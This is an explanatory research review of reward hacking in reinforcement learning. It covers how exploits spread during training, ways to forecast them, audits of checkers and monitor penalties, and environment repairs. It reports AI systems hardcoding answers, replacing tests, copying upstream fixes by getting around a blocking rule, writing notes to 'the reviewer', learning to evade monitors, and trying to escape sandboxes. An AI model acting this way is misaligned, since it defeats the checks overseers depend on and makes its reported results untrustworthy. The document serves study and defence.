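SimHack can compare many orders of the same training problems without training a real model on each one. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand, used SimHack to choose the four most promising, and trained real models on them. They compared these orders with four simpler ones: random, easiest problems first, most exploited problems first, and most exploited problems last.

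On average, takeover took 96.6% more steps with the chosen orders than with the simpler ones. The share of problems solved properly before takeover was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. But the simpler orders include the easiest-first order, which led to an early takeover, so the gain over a random order could be smaller.

The easiest-first result is surprising, because many teams use this order to help a model learn. Deng and colleagues suggest that the order leaves the hard problems for the end, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. This explanation is consistent with the difference between hard and easy problems in the exposure experiments.

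SimHack's estimates also indicate which problems spread an exploit to others. In the runs with visible examples, the three most influential problems were ones where the model had hardcoded expected answers or taken another obvious shortcut. Incomplete solutions that passed the examples by chance were more common, but the obvious shortcuts eventually dominated.

### Does the starting rate matter or not?

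Deng and colleagues found that the initial share of exploits doesn't determine when they take over. A policy that used an exploit more often before training could take much longer to reach the halfway point than one that rarely used it. This seems to contradict the exposure experiments and Prime Intellect's results, in which hidden words mostly took over sooner if they were more common at the start.

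Lyu and colleagues ranked exploits that competed within the same run, so the policy, problems, learning rate and number of trials were the same for all of them. Prime Intellect also kept the task and settings fixed when it compared words. SimHack's forecasts, however, cover runs in which those conditions change, and any of these changes can speed up or delay the discovery of an exploit even if its starting rate is the same.

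The starting rate in the SimHack experiments doesn't measure exposure either, because it includes attempts that earn no reward. If most attempts fail, as they did early in Wu and Tang's experiments, a policy can have a high starting rate but low exposure, so a late takeover would not be surprising.

The two groups also measure the time to different events. An exploit whose rate has risen by five percentage points has only begun to spread, and how long it then takes to reach 50% depends on how many honest solutions compete with it.

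The results are therefore compatible, and the exposure experiments also suggest that starting rates aren't enough to forecast discovery. Exploits with high exposure stayed rare on easy problems, and when fewer exploits were planted, onset came earlier than the formula predicted. Exposure is a good way to rank the exploits within one planned run, but it reliably predicts when they will emerge only if the training is similar to the runs the formula is based on. A team that wants to compare different setups needs something like SimHack or real trial runs.

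### Do more answers per problem bring exploits forward?

The SimHack experiments also varied how many answers the model gave to each problem. Each step had 16 problems, so giving 16, 32 or 64 answers to each produced 256, 512 or 1,024 trials per step. Deng and colleagues report that more answers can lead to an earlier takeover, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

This comparison counts training steps, but each step contains more trials when the model gives more answers. If takeover came at step 120 with 16 answers and at step 60 with 64 answers, the 64-answer run would take half as many steps but twice as many trials (61,440 instead of 30,720). It would have to reach takeover before step 30 to take fewer trials as well.

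Deng and colleagues don't compare by number of trials, and there are reasons to doubt that doing so would show the same effect. GRPO averages its update over the trials in a step, so quadrupling the trials doesn't quadruple the change in the policy. Suppose an exploit occurs in 0.1% of answers and nothing else earns reward. Bay and Yearick's formula for the size of a group's update then gives an expected update about 1.4 times as large with 32 answers per group as with 16, and about twice as large with 64. The table shows the results if the time to takeover shrinks in proportion.

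| Answers per problem | Trials per step | Step at which 30,720 trials are complete | Takeover step by this calculation | Trials before takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 120 | 120 | 30,700 |
| 32 | 512 | 60 | 84 | 43,000 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 30 | 59 | 60,400 |

By this calculation, with more answers per group, takeover happens after fewer steps but more trials. The calculation is rough because AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, adjusts each update to the size and noise of recent ones. Larger groups give less noisy updates, so the policy may move further per step than the table assumes. Takeover might then need about the same number of trials at any group size, which the exposure formula would also imply if it held for other batch sizes.

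Experiments on ordinary learning also give little reason to expect that running more trials at once improves learning per trial. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers for models with 7 billion parameters. The models learned more from each distinct mathematics problem with larger groups, but smaller groups worked better when the computing budget was small. In hide-and-seek, larger batches reduced wall-clock time but not the number of trials needed.

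Random variation between runs makes the effect hard to measure. In the setup with 32 answers per problem, the medians of two groups of five runs differed by 40% on average, more than the 30% drop from step 120 to step 84 in the table. The 325 runs include a record of every step, so a simple check would be to multiply each takeover step by its number of trials.

For now, the evidence supports only the claim that generating more answers per problem can make the exploit take over in fewer training steps. It would also take over in fewer hours if extra hardware generated the additional answers without lengthening each step. Parallel simulation usually has this effect, even if the exploit becomes no easier to learn.

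### Searching for mistakes in the checker

A forecast of exposure can include only exploits that somebody has thought of. To find others, a team can test the checker automatically before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray generates wrong answers, submits each one to a checker and to a stricter version of it, and examines those that only the stricter version rejects. The wrong answers include a correct number followed by a different final answer, a request that names the wrong software tool, and a program that prints the expected result without calculating it.

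Ray's deliberately faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool requests and 56% of the wrong programs. He also tested Math-Verify, an existing checker for mathematics answers, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that his stricter rules rejected. All ten contained the right number but not in the required form, so whether they count as errors depends on the task.

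A second tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool requests, but only because it couldn't read any of them. An audit therefore needs to record how many test cases the checker could read, because a team might otherwise mistake a formatting problem for evidence that the checker is secure.

Ray also measured how quickly a search could find an exploit by submitting answers from a fixed collection. For the faulty mathematics checker, 94 of 100 searches found one within two attempts, and all 100 did within four. Random choice would do as well if about three-quarters of the collection were exploits that the checker accepts. A language model's answers would normally contain far fewer, so the result can't predict how many trials a training run needs.

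Testing the checker measures only the acceptance rate. A team still has to sample the policy, because an exploit that the checker always accepts has almost no exposure if the policy almost never produces it.

### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

A team may be able to estimate how likely an exploit is even if it does not appear in a sample of answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the fact that some prompts are often much more likely than others to produce a given behaviour. They measured the behaviour's probability for each prompt in a small test, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of prompts.

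The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest exploit probability among a set of prompts moves closer to zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the highest probability is typically one in 10,000 among 100 prompts and one in 1,000 among 1,000 prompts. The base-10 logarithm has gone from -4 to -3, so the factor is 0.75.

| Prompts | Exponent | Expected highest probability |
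|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

A test on 1,000 prompts might never show the exploit. But a training set of 100,000 prompts would probably contain at least one prompt for which the policy uses the exploit in about 2% of its answers. If the policy answered that prompt eight times, the exploit would have about a 15% chance of appearing at least once.

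A program can calculate the probability that a model will write a fixed string from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text. Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 therefore doesn't require sampling 10,000 answers. Lyu and colleagues found that these calculated probabilities predicted which exploits would reach onset about as well as counts from sampled answers did. Estimating the probability of an exploit that can take many forms still requires repeated sampling.

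Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases.

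The method assumes that the model stays fixed and that both sets contain the same kinds of prompt. The first assumption fails after one training update. The forecast could help a team judge whether a rare exploit is likely to appear early in a large run, but not whether it will then spread.

### Warning signs after training has begun

Measurements during training can correct a forecast made beforehand. Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests that it could exploit in three ways. At regular intervals, they showed the model the same collection of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. Two other language models scored the replies.

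The three abilities developed one after another. Judging correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, predicting the test results at step 47, and explaining an exploit at step 103. Exploits reached a lasting share of 25% only at about step 164.

A combined score, the share of known exploits for which the model showed all three abilities, crossed 35% about 40 steps before that point. The score helped predict later exploit use even when the current rate was low. Saved versions of the model that used exploits in fewer than 5% of answers but had a high score averaged a 37% exploit rate 20 steps later, compared with 25% for versions that already used exploits in 15% to 30% of answers but had a low score.

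The 40-step warning may not apply to other training runs. Beigi and colleagues say the 35% threshold is descriptive and was not set in advance, although they found the same order of events with nearby thresholds. The questions were also based on known exploits, so the score could miss a new kind.

The score also showed that a low exploit rate can be misleading after the reward changes. When the researchers replaced the flawed tests with complete ones, exploits fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 73%. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests, and exploits returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A forecast based only on the low exploit rate before the flawed tests returned would have put the onset far too late.

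## How to slow discovery, or put it to use

A flaw does little harm if somebody repairs it before the policy learns to exploit it. A faster simulator leaves less time for that repair, because it speeds up discovery but not repair.

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and exploits and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

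The backlog of flawed environments grows each week by the number added minus the number repaired. Suppose a team adds 200 environments a week, 10% of them have a flaw, and reviewers can repair 15 a week. Five flawed environments then go into training unrepaired each week, and the backlog reaches 100 after 20 weeks. A faster simulator wouldn't change these numbers, but it would give the policy more trials per day in each flawed environment.

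In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them and flagged problems in over 10% of the environments. But human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. In a later post, Anthropic says reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

### Scheduling reviews by trials

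A person who reviews 100 randomly chosen trials a day would cover 1.2% of the 8,640 trials that one robot can make in that time, but only about 0.0003% of the 35.4 million that 4,096 simulated copies make.

When people review a smaller percentage of trials, the problem is how much the policy can learn between reviews. A common exploit is no harder to see. If 3% of trials contain it, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many trials there are in total.

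A team can limit this by pausing after a set number of trials instead of a set number of hours. Let G be the number of trials an exploit needs to grow from 3% of trials, when a reviewer would probably see it, to 50%. A pause every G trials gives one chance to catch it during that growth, and a pause every G/2 trials gives two:

hours between reviews = G / (2 × trials per hour)

The table assumes that G is one million.

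| | One robot | 4,096 simulated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per day | 8,640 | 35.4 million |
| Share covered by 100 reviews a day | 1.2% | 0.0003% |
| Time between reviews under the rule | 58 days | 20 minutes |

If the robot's supervisor reviewed the policy daily, they would see it more than 100 times while the exploit grew. In the simulator, the exploit could grow from 3% to 50% in about 40 minutes, long before the next review.

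A team has to take G from earlier runs of a similar task, and G can be far smaller than a million. Prime Intellect's hidden word went from appearing in almost no texts to appearing in half of them in about 20 steps, or 2,560 trials. A cautious team would use the shortest growth period it has measured.

Pausing the simulator to review trials makes a run take longer. If reviewing a trial takes one minute, 100 reviews add 100 minutes to the 20 minutes the simulator needs to run the trials between them. At that rate, a day's worth of simulation would take nearly six days, which is still about 700 times as fast as one robot working without a break.

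The team could instead save a copy of the policy at each review point, continue training, and return to the saved copy if the review finds an exploit. Five reviewers sharing the work could then keep up with the simulator. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of its Claude Mythos Preview model's training in this way. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic also changed the environments before resuming training, because the model could otherwise have learned the behaviour again.

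### Repairing the environment

Removing a flaw is the most direct way to stop an exploit, but the policy may find another route to the same reward. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an example. The team trained a coding agent to fix bugs in real software projects. A copy of such a project can contain its later history, including the fix the agent is supposed to write, so the team removed the branches, the version tags and the links to the online original.

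In later stages of reinforcement learning, the agents tried to reconnect their copy to the original or download the project again. The team couldn't turn off the network, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, the team added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to the project and the name of a network tool. The agent then receives a message that the action is prohibited.

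The report compares training with and without this rule. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the answers as it became more capable, despite the first repair, so a rising test score in that run could reflect better copying as well as better programming. With the rule, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns during training, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. After reading some of the attempts, the team concluded that the rule had "effectively eliminated" the exploits.

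That conclusion may be too strong. The team didn't report how many attempts they read, and finding no exploit in 300 would still be compatible with a rate of up to 1%. The rule also matches only commands of a certain form. Rogero describes agents that looked for copies on other websites when developers restricted the direct route. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, blocking the leading exploit delayed the onset of the next one by only 10 or 20 steps.

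Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same leak. The researchers tracked the exploit during training by counting commands such as one that lists a project's whole history. They then repaired the training environments and report that their model no longer exploits them. Counting specific commands can miss new routes like those the Qwen Team's agents found.

Repairs that cover many tasks at once are especially valuable. The Qwen Team generated about 800,000 programming tasks, which would take one person more than six working years to check at a rate of one a minute. A single blocking rule can protect all the tasks that share a leak. However, a badly chosen rule can speed up an exploit, as Prime Intellect's ban on a letter did.

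### Do easier tasks delay exploits or prevent them?

Easier tasks can slow an exploit because more honest answers earn reward alongside it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this using programming puzzles with a replaceable test function, as in their earlier work. They trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of puzzles, of which it could initially solve 20%, 38% and 49%. They did ten runs on each set, with 400 steps per run and 256 trials per step, and counted a run as hacked once exploits outnumbered correct answers.

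Without any countermeasure, all ten runs on the hardest set became hacked, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Exploits also took over later on the easiest set, by about 70 steps, or roughly 18,000 trials.

To check whether the four runs without a takeover had ended too early, Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps. The exploit rates hardly changed. If the chance of takeover per step had stayed constant, each of the four runs would have had a 40% chance of going another 400 steps without one, and all four would have done so only about 2.6% of the time. The chance probably fell during training, perhaps because honest solutions became more common. Easier tasks therefore seem to have delayed the exploit in some runs and prevented it in others, at least within 800 steps.

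Four runs are not much evidence, though. Their 1,600 additional steps without a takeover are compatible with a chance of up to 0.19% per step. At that rate, half of the runs would have a takeover within another 370 steps. The researchers also didn't test what happens if a policy that has learned on easy puzzles moves to hard ones. The order of problems can have a different effect from their average difficulty, since starting with the easiest led to an early takeover in the SimHack experiments.

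Easier tasks may also conflict with the purpose of training. The Qwen Team removes tasks that are too easy so that its model can learn from informative failures. This conflict didn't appear in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Even among hacked runs, models trained on the easiest set later solved about four percentage points more of the test puzzles than those trained on the hardest.

### Penalties from monitors

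Another option is to subtract reward when a monitor flags an answer. The monitor can be a language model or a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity.

Wong and colleagues compare the average reward for exploits and honest attempts under such a penalty. Suppose an honest solution and an undetected exploit both earn R, and the penalty is also R. The monitor catches a share c of exploits and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and the policy can solve a share h of the tasks honestly. Then:

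average reward from exploiting = R × (1 − c)

average reward from honest attempts = R × (h − f)

Honest attempts earn more reward on average than exploits if h, the share of tasks the policy can solve, is greater than 1 − c + f, where c is the share of exploits the monitor catches and f is the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. With a monitor that catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the policy has to solve more than 20% of the tasks. The model in the experiments could solve about 35% when exploits began to spread, so this monitor would be good enough. A weaker monitor can work if the tasks are easier. If it caught only 70% of exploits and wrongly flagged 30% of honest attempts, the policy would have to solve more than 60% of the tasks.

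The calculation assumes that c stays the same, but a policy can learn to produce exploits that the monitor misses. With simple penalties from realistic monitors, most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with an accuracy of only 70% or 90% did as well or better, because their mistakes were random and gave the policy no pattern to learn. So a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work.

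Small penalties did little to stop exploits, but large ones could make avoiding the monitor more important than solving the puzzles. In one setup with a heavy penalty, the model had stopped seriously attempting the puzzles by the end of 40% of runs.

Discarding suspicious answers instead of penalising them puts less pressure on the policy to evade the monitor. But exploits took over four of ten runs even when the researchers identified and discarded every successful exploit. Training still included failed attempts at the exploit, and answers that replaced the tests but also solved the puzzle. Without a penalty, nothing discouraged the policy from trying the exploit.

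The researchers then combined easier tasks, more sensitive monitors and other improvements in two further settings. In a medical chat task, where the exploit was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, exploitation fell to about the level of a model trained without the flaw. In a biography-writing task, one monitor stopped the model from inventing facts, but the other reduced this by only nine percentage points. All the experiments used one small model and exploits the researchers already knew about, so a monitor might do worse against an unfamiliar exploit.

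### Randomising the simulator's physics

A simulator can vary its physics between trials so that a policy can't rely on one exact setting. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues used this method to train a robot arm to push a puck in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017). They varied 95 properties, including masses, friction and the delay between actions, and trained the policy to earn the highest average reward across the variations.

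If an exploit works in only a share q of the variations, the policy earns reward for only that share of its attempts at the exploit, so exposure is multiplied by q. Suppose friction varies evenly between 70% and 130% of its normal value. An exploit that works only when friction is within 1% of normal then works in one trial out of 30. If it also requires an object's size to be within 1% of normal, and size varies evenly by up to 5% either way, it works in one trial out of 150.

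Randomisation also reduces a statistical error that *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls simulation optimisation bias. Suppose two policies both average 10 points over all variations of a simulator, but in any one variation each scores either 8 or 12 by chance. If a team picks whichever policy does better in a single variation, the chosen policy will score 12 three-quarters of the time and seem to average 11. Testing in many variations brings the measured average closer to 10. The paper argues that any optimisation method will exploit a simulator's errors for such "virtual" improvements.

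Experiments with real robots support the method, though mostly indirectly. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of target positions. With all randomisations, the real hand reached a median of 13 targets. Without the variation in physics it reached two, and without any randomisation it reached none.

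*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a similar failure. A policy trained without randomisation stayed upright in the simulator about as often as the others, but the real bicycle vibrated strongly and fell over immediately.

Neither experiment counted exploits, and ordinary inaccuracies in a simulator can also make a policy fail on a real robot. The results show that randomisation makes policies less dependent on exact settings, which should weaken exploits that depend on them.

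Randomisation can make training much longer. The hand's policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of real time, to learn with randomisation, compared with about three years and 1.5 hours without it. Randomisation can therefore suppress a simulator exploit while giving the policy longer to find an exploit in the reward formula. If that reward exploit worked under any physics, it would have had about 33 times as much experience in which to appear.

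A policy with memory might also get around the protection by learning to use an exploit only in the variations where it works. Peng's and Andrychowicz's groups both gave their policies memory so that the policies could identify the current physics from the first few movements and adapt, but neither group reports this kind of selective exploitation.

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) warns that very wide ranges of variation can produce unrealistic situations and make the physics simulation break down, which could add new exploits. The researchers instead began with a narrow range and adjusted it using trials on the real robot. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes randomisation as protection against overfitting to individual versions of a simulator. It does not protect against a flaw that all the versions share. Randomly arranged walls helped the hide-and-seek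 agents reach more stages, including box surfing.

### Using fast discovery to find flaws first

A team can also speed up discovery to find flaws before the system is in use. If the simulator and the real world share a flaw, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per trial would probably appear within two hours in the 4,096 simulated copies. If nobody looked for it there, 1,000 robots in use by customers, each making 960 trials a day, would produce it about once a day.

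Anthropic similarly recommends that, before an evaluation, its partners ask the model itself to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.

Game developers have studied learning agents as testers for longer. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) estimates that testing Battlefield V manually would take about 500,000 hours, or 300 years of work for one person. Scripted bots do much of this testing, but developers may have to rewrite the scripts when the game changes. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that developers can retrain learning agents instead, and can run thousands of them on a few machines.

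An agent's reward affects which bugs it finds. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) presents RELINE, a method that rewards agents for finding performance problems as well as for playing. The researchers planted bugs in two games and counted how many of 1,000 trials revealed at least one bug, at least two, and so on. RELINE found bugs more often than an agent rewarded only for playing.

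One of the games, CartPole, shows why. The player moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. An agent that tends to drift left will find a bug on the left during normal play. To find another on the right in the same trial, it has to change direction without dropping the pole, which is difficult and earns nothing extra in the normal game.

More computing doesn't necessarily help an agent with the wrong goal. *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing* (2020) tested agents that planned their moves by searching ahead. In a small grid game, those that pursued the game's score found at most 44% of the bugs. With more computing time per move, they found 40%. Nearly all the agents that imitated human testers found every bug, while the human testers together found 90%. In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019), reinforcement learning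 agents that imitated human testers also found all the bugs in a game of the same size.

Some bugs are hard to recognise even when an agent triggers them. Unlike a crash, a logic bug, such as a mismatch between what the game should do and what it does, can look like normal play. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) compared TITAN, a tester built on language models, with Wuji, an earlier reinforcement-learning tester, and with people. TITAN found 82% of the bugs, Wuji about 45.5% and the people about 18%. These shares are uncertain because they correspond to nine, five and two bugs out of 11, but the paper reports nine bugs in total. Wuji missed logic bugs because it often repeated one automatic combat action.

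These studies mostly report the share of known bugs found. RELINE's count per 1,000 trials is the closest to a discovery rate. None of the studies shows how many unknown exploits remain. Learning agents are likely to miss flaws that earn no reward in the test, need skills the agents don't have, or exist only outside the simulator. A weak policy is especially likely to miss exploits, since the Qwen Team's agents found new ones as they became more capable.

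A model used to test environments for exploits should not later be released as the product. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems more than it had before this training. Rogero describes a different approach, inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploits are acceptable. This lets developers find an environment's flaws while reducing the risk that the model learns to disobey instructions, though the method has known gaps.

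A separate test policy avoids some of this risk. The team can train it to find exploits, discard it, repair the environment and start the real policy from a copy that has never trained on the flaws. But if the test finds 50 exploits a week and the team can repair only 15, a faster simulator will lengthen the list of unrepaired exploits. In that case, the team should repair the exploits with the highest exposure first and keep the other affected environments out of training.
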